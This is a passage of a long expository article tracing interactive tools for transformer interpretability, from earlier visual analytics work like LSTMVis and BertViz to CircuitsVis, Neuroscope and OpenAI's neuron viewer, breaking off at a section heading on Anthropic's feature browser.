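# Interactive interfaces for transformer interpretability since 2022: from CircuitsVis to attribution-graph explorers

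## What is inside a transformer, and what earlier visualization tools had learned

Interactive interfaces for transformer interpretability are software tools for examining a language model's internal computations. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and interpretability is the study of how such a network produces its output. Engineers choose the network's layout, but training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody writes down what they are for. Since late 2022, researchers have tried to find out by building plots that run inside programming notebooks, web pages about a single unit of a model, public libraries of such pages, and explorers for graphs that trace one output back through the model to the input.

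Many of these researchers came from machine learning. A separate field, visual analytics, designs interactive displays for analysing data and tests them with users. Its researchers were building displays of neural networks as early as 2005, and by 2022 they had published considerable advice on what such displays need. It is hard to judge how much of that advice reached the newer tools, and how much their builders rediscovered, without knowing what a transformer contains and what the advice was.

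### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It replaces every token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that change them. A model such as GPT-2 uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Google trained BERT, a 2018 model that several of the older tools display, to fill in hidden words instead.

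An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the model computes while processing an input. Activations change with the input, unlike weights, which stay fixed after training. Anyone with a trained network can pass data through it and recover the activations at any layer, as Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) note in their survey, *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*.

A transformer computes so many internal numbers that they are hard to inspect. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on one of the newer tools, uses Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The model has 26 layers, and between layers it keeps a running vector of 2,304 numbers for each token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, because every component of the model reads from it and adds its result back into it. Counting one vector per token at each layer, a ten-token sentence produces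 about 600,000 numbers in the residual stream alone.

Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on each token's vector separately. Each unit of the MLP, called a neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, one number per token, so a display can show a neuron's behaviour on a text by shading each token according to that number.

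### Attention heads and their two halves

An attention head lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at others. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) gives an example from GPT-2. After a sentence in which a doctor asks a nurse a question, one head makes "She" draw strongly on "nurse", while "He" draws more on "doctor". The strengths for all pairs of tokens make up the head's attention pattern.

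The head computes the pattern in two steps. For every token it multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$ is then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The sum over $m$ runs over all tokens that token $i$ may draw on, which are the token itself and everything before it in GPT-2, and the whole text in BERT. This function, the softmax, turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_o$, and adds the result to the residual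 stream at position $i$.

Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *exBERT*, write the head as a single formula that leaves out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$ and the output matrix:

$$h = \mathrm{softmax}\big((Y W_q)(Y W_k)^\top\big)\,(Y W_v)$$

$Y$ is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors. Inside the softmax, $W_q$ and $W_k$ matter only through their product $W_q W_k^\top$, which interpretability researchers call the QK circuit; it determines where the head attends. Outside the softmax, $W_v$ and the output matrix $W_o$ form the OV circuit, $W_v W_o$, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

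A plot of attention weights therefore shows only the QK half of a head's computation, not the OV half. A head can attend strongly to a token but copy almost nothing from it. In GPT-2, for example, many heads direct much of their attention to the first token of the text. Vig interprets this as probably "null attention", which occurs when a head has no match elsewhere in the text. Value vectors were among the things he still hoped to display.

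### Features and sparse autoencoders

To learn what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the neuron most, called its top-activating examples. Sometimes these passages share an obvious theme, but often they fall into several unrelated groups. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and use the same term for attention heads that do several unrelated jobs. Polysemantic neurons are awkward to display because a page about one has no single subject.

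One response is to stop treating the neuron as the natural unit. A model may represent a property of the text as a direction in its activations, a particular combination of many neurons, and such a direction is what researchers mean by a feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that they train to find candidate features. It takes an activation vector from the language model, rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, and tries to lose as little as possible in the process. Li and colleagues give its two equations:

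$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The first equation is the encoder, the second the decoder. The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is one activation vector from the model. For the residual stream of Gemma-2-2b it has 2,304 entries.
- $W_{enc}$ is a learned matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying it by $x$ gives each feature a score.
- $b_{enc}$ is a learned offset, one number per feature, that shifts the score up or down.
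- $f$ is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero, or a variant of it.
- $z$ is the resulting list of feature activations, with 16,384 entries in the autoencoders that Li and colleagues use. Most are zero.
- $W_{dec}$ is a learned matrix with one column per feature. That column is the feature's direction.
- $b_{dec}$ is a learned vector that the decoder adds every time.
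- $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, which should come close to $x$.

Suppose only two entries of $z$ are above zero on some token: 3.0 for a feature that responds to ducks and 1.5 for one that responds to the colour yellow. The decoder then returns 3.0 times the duck column, plus 1.5 times the yellow column, plus $b_{dec}$. This decomposition is attractive because it describes a vector of 2,304 entries with two words and two numbers.

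Sparsity, the rule that most of $z$ must be zero, does not come about by itself. In the common form of training, the autoencoder minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the first term measures what the reconstruction loses and the second charges a price, set by $\lambda$, for every unit of feature activation. Other versions cap the number of nonzero entries directly. With more features than there are entries in $x$ and no such pressure, the network could reconstruct its input well with features that mean nothing to anybody.

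Transcoders are closely related to SAEs. They use the same kind of sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so the features approximate the layer's computation rather than describe a single state.

An autoencoder learns features without a list of concepts to look for, so the features have no names until someone supplies them. Li and colleagues stress that the features may not match human concepts at all, and that researchers need to check separately whether they reflect the model's real computation. Gemma-2-2b is small by current standards, but one autoencoder for each of its 26 layers gives 425,984 features in total. That is too many for a person to read through, so researchers need an interface to search them, inspect the evidence for a proposed name, and find out whether the name is wrong.

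### What the older tools let a user do

Visual analytics researchers faced a version of this problem before transformers existed. Recurrent networks, the transformer's predecessors in language processing, take in text one word at a time and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each word to the next. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) let a user mark a phrase and set a threshold. It found the entries of the hidden state that stayed above the threshold throughout the phrase, then searched the dataset for other passages where the same entries were high. When the researchers marked "a very marked improvement" in newspaper text, all the matches were other noun phrases, although the network had been trained only to predict the next word.

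Two years later, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) built *Seq2Seq-Vis* for translation models. A user could follow a mistranslation through five stages of the model, look up the training sentences with the most similar internal states, and force a different word into the translation to see how it continued.

Vig's BertViz showed a transformer's attention at three scales. One view showed every head as a thumbnail, a second drew a chosen head's attention as lines between words, and a third displayed the entries of the query and key vectors to show how they produced the attention weights. With exBERT, Hoover and colleagues let users hide a word and search an annotated book, *The Wizard of Oz*, for the fifty tokens whose vectors were most similar to the vector at the hidden word's position. They hid the verb "escape" in a sentence and repeated the search at higher layers of BERT. At layer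 1, the closest matches were punctuation marks and words like "the". By layer 6 they were mostly verbs, so the hidden word's part of speech could be read from the vector halfway through the model.

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) described LIT, Google's general workbench, in which a user could load a model and a dataset, find odd cases, edit them and watch predictions and accuracy figures change. *Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) returned to attention heads and let a user pick them out by how closely each one followed the grammar or the meaning of a sentence.

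Larger models have long since replaced the ones these tools display. In a 2025 literature review, Li and colleagues place LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis among the early works, and BertViz and exBERT in a later phase focused on attention.

### Six design lessons

Six pieces of advice recur in these papers: starting with named users and their tasks; showing an overview first, then filtering, then giving detail on demand; linking the views; letting users test a guess by changing the input or the model; supporting comparison; and evaluating with users. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others, and in one case two of the papers support different conclusions.

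Strobelt and colleagues give the clearest account of starting a design from its users' needs. Before designing LSTMVis, they met members of a language-processing group and a computational biology group, and distinguished three roles: architects, who invent new kinds of network; trainers, who apply known kinds to new data; and end users, who use a finished network and want to know why it fails. They chose to serve architects first. Their goals for architects were to form a hypothesis about what the hidden state captures, to refine or reject it, and to compare models and datasets. They also listed five tasks that the display had to support, each tied to a goal. Visual analytics researchers call this step task analysis.

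An early prototype showed the hidden state as a heatmap, which implied that the order of its entries mattered, although the model doesn't use that order. A second prototype had users draw selections on the curves of the hidden state, which felt remote from the text they were asking about. The final version let them select words instead. Vig started from the model's structure, organising BertViz by the model's parts at three levels of detail and suggesting a use for each view after building it.

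The standard reference for the second lesson is Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996), which summarises it as "overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand". He called this only a useful starting point. Dodrio follows it closely. BERT has 144 attention heads, which produce $144 \times n^2$ attention weights for a text of $n$ tokens. Wang and colleagues reduce these to a grid of 144 circles, one per head. Each head gets a grammar score, which is how often the token a word attends to most is that word's grammatical partner, measured on the relation where the head does best. It also gets a meaning score, which compares the attention each token receives with the token's sentiment or its importance for the model's prediction. A circle's colour shows which score is higher, its darkness shows how high that score is, and its size shows how sharply the head attends on average. A user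 scans the grid and clicks a circle to see the head's attention pattern on a sentence. *AttentionViz* (2023) later used the same layout, with all heads shown at once, for plots of query and key vectors.

LSTMVis, by contrast, starts from a phrase the user already finds interesting and looks for similar ones. Strobelt and colleagues first tried an overview, but gave it up because projections of all hidden states and summary statistics did little to reveal patterns in large datasets. An overview can still suit Dodrio, because its 144 items have a fixed arrangement and each carries a score with a known meaning. The entries of a hidden state have neither names nor a meaningful order, so an overview of them gives a newcomer little to go on. Unlabelled SAE features are much more like these entries than like BERT's heads in this respect, so a later tool that skips the overview has not necessarily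 ignored the lesson of earlier tools.

Linked views are displays of the same data in which a selection in one shows up in the others. In Dodrio, pointing at a word in the diagram of a sentence's grammar highlights that word and its connections in the attention graph, and clicking in the overview changes what the other panels display. Wang and colleagues take this technique, called "linking and brushing", from statistical graphics of the 1980s. When a user selects a cluster of points on a map of the dataset, LIT goes beyond highlighting and recomputes the model's accuracy on just those examples. The first version of BertViz did not link its three views, and Vig named a single interface for moving among them as future work. However, Hohman and colleagues warn that many linked displays on one screen can overwhelm users.

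The best case for letting users intervene is a worked example in Seq2Seq-Vis. A German sentence about journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets came out in English as "when it gets to the streets"; the word for "dark" (*dunkel*) had vanished. Strobelt and colleagues describe how an analyst would look for the fault, stage by stage:

1. The encoder turns the German words into vectors. The twenty training examples closest to the vector for *dunkel* mostly use the word in the same sense, so this stage looks sound.
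2. The decoder keeps track of the English sentence so far. Its states after "gets" and "streets" resemble states that led to "dark" or "darkness" in the training data.
3. Attention links the English position to the German words, and the link to *dunkel* is strong.
4. The prediction stage gives "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark", but the two are close.
5. The search stage keeps only a handful of partial translations alive at each step, and none of those it kept contained "dark".

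The analyst now suspects that the search caused the error. When she clicks on "dark" in the list of candidate words, the tool forces that choice and the rest of the sentence comes out correctly. The four earlier stages of inspection had narrowed the possible causes, but only this test showed what the model would have produced if the search had kept the right word. The tool also lets a user overwrite the attention weights at a chosen word, which changes the model's computation instead of its text.

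LIT lets users run the same kind of test on the input. A colour map of one film review suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were behind the model's negative rating of "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." When Tenney and colleagues deleted "not", the rating became strongly positive; when they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it became mildly positive. Such tests matter even more for attention displays, because researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output. Hoover and colleagues note this dispute, ongoing when they wrote, and warn that relying on the weights alone can lead to faulty interpretations. Suggestive patterns in other displays also need checking. When a pattern in LSTMVis suggested that a network separated noun phrases from verb phrases, Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the tool could neither confirm nor deny this, and they checked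 it with a separate statistical analysis of all the annotated phrases.

LIT develops the fifth lesson, comparison, most fully. One of the six "user journeys" Tenney and colleagues describe is to compare two models on the same data, or one model on two inputs, side by side, with every panel duplicated automatically. They applied this to a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Comparing two versions of a sentence with different pronouns shows whether the model's answer changes, but establishing that the change is systematic requires comparing groups of sentences. In occupations where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, and where the pronoun did refer to the worker, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time.

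Other tools show the things being compared in a single view. Seq2Seq-Vis overlays a second example on the first in another colour. Using a small model that rewrites dates as digits, Strobelt and colleagues compared an input in March with one in May. Because both names begin with "Ma", the attention differed only at the letters that distinguish them, "r" and "c" in March and "y" in May. Dodrio compares parts of a model instead, with a view that shows several attention heads on the same sentence.

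Hohman and colleagues distinguish between evaluating whether a display helps people understand a model and evaluating whether people can operate the display. In the work they surveyed, visualization researchers often interviewed AI experts before building a tool and usually illustrated the finished tool with example uses. Some also tested it in user studies. In papers from the AI community, most authors ran no user study.

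The tools described here confirm that picture and do not reflect well on visual analytics. Vig, Hoover and colleagues, and Tenney and colleagues present cases that they worked through themselves. Wang and colleagues note that little work has measured whether such systems help, and say they plan a study of their own. LSTMVis has the most evidence. Its developers put it online in June 2016 and tracked its use for 300 days. About 5,600 people visited in the first week. By the end of the period, the site had some 19,500 page views, around 400 programmers had marked the code as a favourite, and more than 95 had copied it to make changes. Only about 10% of visitors tried the online demonstration, and most of those repeated the examples from the introductory video.

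The comments were more useful than the counts. Visitors asked for annotations beside the text and for the model's top predictions, and Strobelt and colleagues added both. A researcher from outside the project, who was training a network on a genome of 2.3 billion base pairs, contacted them, used LSTMVis on his own model, and noticed that one layer was using very few of its available states. Even so, nobody measured whether people who work with LSTMVis reach more correct conclusions about a network than people who work without it. Visual analytics had clearly stated the rule "evaluate with users" and partly followed it. Most of the earlier tools did not meet that standard, so it would be unfair to hold later ones to it.

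### The other ancestor: Distill and OpenAI Microscope

The newer interfaces also descend from work inside machine learning, including *Distill*, an online journal that published articles with interactive figures from 2017 to 2021. Most of its contributors were machine learning researchers, but some, including Martin Wattenberg, were visualization researchers. Hohman and colleagues describe one article in which a reader writes a few words by hand on the screen and watches a network predict the next strokes, with its activations displayed alongside.

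The articles with the most influence on interpretability concerned networks that classify images. Their central technique was feature visualization, in which a program starts from an image and repeatedly changes it to raise the activation of one chosen neuron, producing a synthetic picture of what the neuron responds to most. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 *Distill* article by Chris Olah and colleagues, combined such pictures with attribution in one interactive display. Attribution estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer. Hohman and colleagues thought that such combinations could lead to major breakthroughs, but they also recorded doubts about whether a neuron has a consistent meaning across different inputs and whether the synthetic picture captures that meaning. This is the problem of the polysemantic neuron as it arose in image networks.

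OpenAI Microscope, launched in 2020, turned the technique into a reference collection. It gave every neuron in a set of well-known image models its own page, with a synthetic picture and the real images that activated the neuron most. Each page had its own address, so researchers who disagreed about a neuron could look at the same evidence. Most visual analytics tools start from an example or a question that the user brings, whereas Microscope starts from the model's parts and presents the same kind of evidence for each. The makers of Microscope and the *Distill* articles published their interfaces for readers to try, but seldom ran user studies.

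## CircuitsVis: attention and activation plots inside a notebook

The *Distill* articles and OpenAI Microscope presented finished results, but during an experiment, a researcher needs to look at numbers the model just produced and decide what to run next. Interpretability researchers often work in a notebook, a document of short code blocks, called cells, with each cell's output directly beneath it. Jupyter is the usual program for this, and Google Colab runs notebooks on Google's computers.

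### PySvelte's four goals

In 2021 the AI company Anthropic released a small library for putting interactive plots into notebooks. Anthropic's *PySvelte* starts from a mismatch between two sets of tools. Researchers train and study models in Python, but the web's own languages (HTML, CSS and JavaScript) are much better for interactive graphics. Using one set for both jobs is a serious handicap, and working in both at once is hard too. Anthropic gave the library four goals:

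- to make it easy to build custom plots with web tools and use them from Python;
- to encourage plots that are modular and reusable;
- to make it easy to publish a plot as a lasting page of its own;
- to let researchers who know nothing about web technology use plots that their colleagues have made.

These goals identify a user and an obstacle, but they concern making and sharing plots in general. They don't include a list of what a researcher needs to find out about a model, which Strobelt and colleagues had provided for LSTMVis.

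Svelte, which gives the library its name, is a framework for building web pages out of components. A component is a self-contained piece of a page with named inputs, such as a chart that takes a list of numbers. PySvelte turned one into a Python function in four steps:

1. A developer saves a component in the library's source folder. Anthropic's example, `Hello`, takes one input called `name`.
2. The function `pysvelte.Hello()` becomes available in Python, and the notebook can suggest the names of its inputs.
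3. A researcher calls `pysvelte.Hello(name="World")`. The library compiles the component if necessary and converts the data, including NumPy arrays (Python's standard format for grids of numbers), into a form that JavaScript can use.
4. The notebook displays the result under the cell.

A developer could add a Python file to check the data before it reached the browser. After some setup, a researcher could also publish the plot as a separate page and share it with colleagues on Slack.

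The library included `AttentionMulti`, a component from Anthropic's own research that draws the attention patterns of several heads. Anthropic offered the library as an example of one way to solve the problem and warned in capital letters that it was "totally unsupported". It archived the repository on 23 December 2021, making it read-only.

### From Python to the browser

TransformerLensOrg's *CircuitsVis* repository dates from 5 November 2022 and lists Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda as its authors. Nanda had written TransformerLens, a Python library for reading and changing a model's activations, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and becoming frustrated with the available open-source tools. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* describes CircuitsVis as Cooney's library, based on PySvelte.

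CircuitsVis uses React, a more common web framework than Svelte, but the more important change is where compilation happens. PySvelte compiled components on the researcher's machine. CircuitsVis offers them ready-made on a content delivery network, a set of servers that supply copies of public files. An older copy of TransformerLens' notebook shows what the Python function produces. For the test call `hello("Neel")`, it writes a short piece of HTML with three parts:

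- an empty block with a generated name, to mark the place for the plot;
- a line of JavaScript that fetches the component from the network;
- the data, `{"name": "Neel"}`, in JSON, a text format for structured data.

The browser runs the script and draws the component in the empty block. A real attention plot works the same way, but with a list of tokens and a large array instead of the name.

This arrangement makes the ready-made plots simple to install, but they need an internet connection. Developers do slightly more work than with PySvelte, because they must write a short Python function for every new React component and issue a release before it can be loaded over the network. According to the package's documentation, CircuitsVis components also work in an ordinary web page, which partly meets PySvelte's goal of lasting, shareable pages.

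CircuitsVis sends data from Python to the plot but not back, so clicking a token changes the drawing but cannot rerun the model or select data for the next cell. General-purpose libraries such as anywidget have since made two-way plots easier to build. The podcast Talk Python describes anywidget as a great simplification for people who make their own notebook widgets.

Cooney and Nanda's library has four main kinds of plot:

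- **Attention patterns** show one or more heads on a text. The user supplies the tokens and an array of weights with three dimensions: head, reading token, and token read from.
- **Coloured tokens** shade each token by one number. The README's example gives "My" the value 0.123 and "tokens" the value −0.226. The numbers can be anything that has one value per token, such as a neuron's activations or the model's prediction errors.
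- **Neuron activations over text** apply the same shading to many neurons, with menus for choosing the layer and the neuron.
- **Top tokens** rank the tokens in the supplied texts by a chosen neuron's activation.

The first plot of a model's internals in the TransformerLens notebook is an attention plot from CircuitsVis. Nanda runs a 33-token sentence through GPT-2 small, saves all the activations, and passes the first layer's attention weights to the plot as a 12 × 33 × 33 array, with one grid for each head. He designed TransformerLens to keep the time between having an idea and seeing the result as short as possible, and the plot suits that aim because it takes one line of code.

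### Reading an induction head

The notebook's second use of the plot shows how to read it. An induction head helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In an article about Michael Jordan, many surnames could follow the first "Michael". At the next "Michael", the induction head attends to "Jordan", the token that followed the first "Michael", and so helps the model predict it again. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before.

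Nanda looks for such heads using random tokens, which have no grammar or meaning and so are predictable only when they repeat. He generates 50 random tokens, repeats them, and measures the model's loss, which is high when it predicts the next token badly. The loss falls from very high to low at the halfway point, where the repetition begins. To find the heads responsible, he averages each head's attention to the token 49 places back. Head 5 in layer 5 (TransformerLens counts both from zero) has an extremely high score.

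He then repeats a shorter sequence of 20 random tokens and plots that head alone. Repeating three tokens, A B C, once shows the principle in idealised form. Each row is a token that attends, and each column is a token it may attend to. A large dot marks strong attention, a small dot marks almost none, and the empty cells are later tokens, which GPT-2 cannot attend to.

| Reading token | A | B | C | A | B | C |
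|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A | ● | | | | | |
| 2: B | ● | · | | | | |
| 3: C | ● | · | · | | | |
| 4: A | · | ● | · | · | | |
| 5: B | · | · | ● | · | · | |
| 6: C | · | · | · | ● | · | · |

The tokens in the first three rows have no earlier copy, so they attend to the first token, as in Vig's "null attention". From row 4 on, each token attends to the token that followed its earlier copy. The second A attends to B, the second B to C, and the second C to the A that came after the first C. These cells form a diagonal line two places back, one less than the length of the repeated sequence. In Nanda's example, the line runs from row 21, column 2, to row 40, column 21, always 19 places back. He calls it the "induction stripe".

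Interaction helps the user distinguish stripes that look similar but have different meanings. A head that attends to the previous copy of the same token would produce a stripe 20 places back, which is hard to tell from one 19 places back in a grid of 40 rows. Hovering over a token shows which earlier tokens it attends to, so the user can check the pair. Clicking locks the selection while the pointer moves elsewhere. If the user passes in the whole layer, each of its 12 heads gets a small grid, and hovering over one singles out its pattern. One notebook cell therefore combines an overview, details on demand and linked views on a small scale.

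Like any attention plot, the stripe shows only the QK half of the head's computation, not whether the head copies the token. Random tokens are also a narrow test. In *HeadVis*, a later tool for viewing heads across a whole dataset, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) write that a head's behaviour across the dataset "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns more generally that people have to interpret visualizations and may overgeneralise from them, so any claim needs further experiments. Nanda's example partly follows this advice, since he used a numerical score to pick out the head before plotting it.

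### Where the view stops scaling

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each head's attention pattern for $n$ tokens has $n^2$ cells, of which at most $n(n+1)/2$ can be above zero, because the cells for later tokens are always zero. The model accepts at most 1,024 tokens.

| Tokens in the text | Cells per head | Cells for one layer | Cells for all 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
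| 33 | 1,089 | 13,068 | 156,816 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 12 million | 144 million |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 12.6 million | 151 million |

A 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about two million pixels, so two heads on a 1,000-token text would fill it at one pixel per cell. In a thumbnail 100 pixels wide, each pixel stands for ten tokens, and a stripe one cell wide may fade or disappear. Transferring the data is also a problem. If each weight takes about ten characters of JSON, one head on this text needs roughly 10 megabytes and a layer of 12 heads needs 120, all inside the notebook's output.

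Users therefore have to narrow down the data before plotting it. TransformerLens can save memory by stopping the model after a given layer and storing only the attention weights, but the user still has to know which layer to keep. The neuron plot has the same problem. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, 3,072 in each layer, so the layer and neuron menus are useful mainly to someone who already has a neuron in mind.

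CircuitsVis is good for inspecting attention patterns by hand, but researchers have to identify the heads of interest some other way. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* starts from this limitation, noting that many interpretability papers rely on manual inspection once those heads have been identified. The project groups heads by the patterns they produce.

### Compared with BertViz

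Vig's BertViz already displayed attention in notebooks before PySvelte existed. BertViz works with most models from Hugging Face, the main public library of language models, and a user needs one line, `head_view(attention, tokens)`, to draw a plot. The two tools overlap in some functions and differ in others:

| Function | BertViz | CircuitsVis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in one layer | Lines between tokens | Grids and shaded text |
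| All layers and heads | Thumbnail of every head | No separate view; the user chooses which heads to pass in |
| Query and key vectors | Separate view of their entries | None |
| Attention between two texts, as in translation | Yes | No; it takes one list of tokens |
| Numbers other than attention | Query and key entries only | Coloured tokens, neuron activations, top tokens |
| Large inputs | Option to draw only chosen layers | The user cuts the arrays in Python |

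BertViz has more features for visualizing attention than CircuitsVis, including thumbnails that give the overview CircuitsVis lacks. For larger models or inputs, the BertViz documentation recommends limiting the layers shown to keep the display responsive.

The grid is better for showing patterns that depend on the distance between tokens. An induction head appears in BertViz as parallel lines that become crowded as the text grows, but in a grid it remains a single stripe. CircuitsVis also lets researchers colour tokens by values that BertViz was not designed to show, such as loss, a neuron's activation or the effect of an experiment, without writing any web code. That is PySvelte's fourth goal, and CircuitsVis meets it better than PySvelte did. The CircuitsVis README does not mention BertViz, so it is unclear whether BertViz influenced the design.

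### What it leaves to the user

CircuitsVis plots texts that the user supplies. It has no dataset of its own, so the user has to collect a neuron's top-activating examples separately. It also has no way to search for a head or neuron. A later tool, pattern-lens, whose developer credits CircuitsVis for much of its interface, addresses some of these limitations. It computes and saves attention patterns for many prompts in advance, then lets the user filter the figures by model, layer, head and prompt in a web page.

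Users also intervene on the model outside the plot, through TransformerLens, which lets them attach a function, called a hook, to an activation and replace its value while the model runs. In the demo, Nanda sets the value vectors of one head in layer 0 to zero, and the loss on the 33-token sentence rises from 3.999 to 5.453. In the older copy of the notebook, the same code raises the loss only to 4.117, and there is no explanation for the difference in either copy.

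In a longer example, GPT-2 small rates "John" as more likely than "Mary" after "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to", and the reverse when John is the giver. Nanda runs the second version but replaces the residual stream at one layer and one token with its value from the first, then measures how far the prediction shifts toward "John". Repeating this for every layer and token shows that the relevant information stays at the giver's name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token. He plots the results as a heatmap with Plotly, a general plotting library.

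In a notebook, the surrounding code is part of the interface. This gives users far more freedom to intervene than Seq2Seq-Vis offered, but only if they can program. They can test a guess in the next cell, so it would be harsh to say that the older lesson about such tests was ignored in CircuitsVis. User testing is a clearer omission, since the project's documentation reports neither interviews before the design nor a study of whether the plots help people reach correct conclusions.

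Development has slowed, but people still use the library. Socket, a company that monitors software packages, recorded 447 weekly downloads of the JavaScript version in February 2025 and listed its last update as 1 November 2023. The download count excludes Python installations, the usual route for notebook users. As of March 2025, the latest recorded change to the repository was on 18 December 2024, when it had 15 open issues. Users had given it 235 stars, compared with 8,073 in June 2026 for BertViz, an older library with a wider audience. The TransformerLens demo still installed CircuitsVis in January 2026.

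Other developers have also copied its plots and code. In April 2026, mlxterp's *attention visualization* page offered notebook plots in the style of CircuitsVis. AMICI, a package that applies attention to biological data, adapts code from a version of CircuitsVis that the interpretability researcher Callum McDougall had modified. That code includes value-weighted attention, which scales each attention weight by the size of the value vector at the attended token, so tokens that receive attention but contribute little appear fainter in the plot.

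## Feature dashboards: one page for each neuron or feature

With CircuitsVis, a researcher has to find texts that activate a neuron before plotting its activations. A feature dashboard has a page for each neuron or feature, showing passages that activate it, found in advance by searching a large dataset. OpenAI Microscope had earlier offered similar pages for image models.

### Neuroscope's twenty passages

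Neel Nanda applied this design to language models in 2022 with a website called Neuroscope. It has a page for each neuron in a range of small models, showing the 20 passages that activated the neuron most. Neuroscope had no counterpart to Microscope's synthetic pictures, which are made by adjusting an image little by little, because text can't be changed by less than one token. Readers therefore had to rely almost entirely on the passages.

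Nanda ran each model on the kind of text it was trained on, using 2 billion tokens for the models trained on the Pile, a public collection of many sorts of text, and 9 billion for those trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Some neurons respond to very specific text. For example, neuron 456 in a one-layer model responds to "the" after "love" in what look like readers' comments on arts-and-crafts blogs. Few researchers would have thought to test for that, which is a good reason to browse neurons instead of checking them against a prepared list of properties.

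He also warned that a page is easy to misread. A neuron that seems to respond to cutlery may respond only to forks. One that seems to respond to romance novels may respond to all fiction, if most of the fiction in the dataset is romance. He advised writing new texts meant to disprove the guess and running the model on them in a separate interactive tool. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) note in *GLUScope* that Neuroscope offers little beyond the passages and hasn't kept up with newer models.

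### OpenAI's neuron viewer and its scores

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, added a written explanation to the page and a score for how good it was. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for both:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
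2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some passages, and guesses the neuron's activation on every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations, so an explanation that allows perfect guesses scores 1.

OpenAI generated and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and OpenAI called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting". The explanations also describe only what a neuron responds to, not its effect. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

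The neuron viewer, the website OpenAI published with these results, has more on each page than Neuroscope. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the examples come from several ranges, from the top 0.1% of activations to the bottom 50%, and the page also lists related neurons and the tokens that best match the neuron's input and output weights.

Four months later, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the score at the top of a page could be trusted. They took 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, they had another model, GPT-3.5, list words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron responded. They also collected sentences in which the neuron did respond and checked whether the explanation covered them. The neurons responded to 64%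 of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", failed to respond to a mention of Thursday and responded to something in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Explanations assigned to neurons at random did far worse, so GPT-4 had found something. Among these 300 neurons, however, a higher score did not go with a more accurate explanation; the correlation was −0.1. Huang and colleagues trace this to the ten passages behind each score, five with top activations and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is

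$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The other 99.5% of the time, nothing in the sample exposes the mistake, and half of the explanation is wrong.

The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as a response, whereas OpenAI had said only that these explanations account for most of a neuron's behaviour at its highest activations. But a user who reads "days of the week" on a neuron's page will take it to describe the neuron's behaviour in general. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as the explanations imply. On prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a "years" neuron's activation with its value from a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no such effect across their tests of this kind.

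The method has remained in use longer than the viewer's model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extends it from neurons to SAE features. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* is the original version, which Johnny Lin adapted for newer models.

### Anthropic's feature browser, panel by panel

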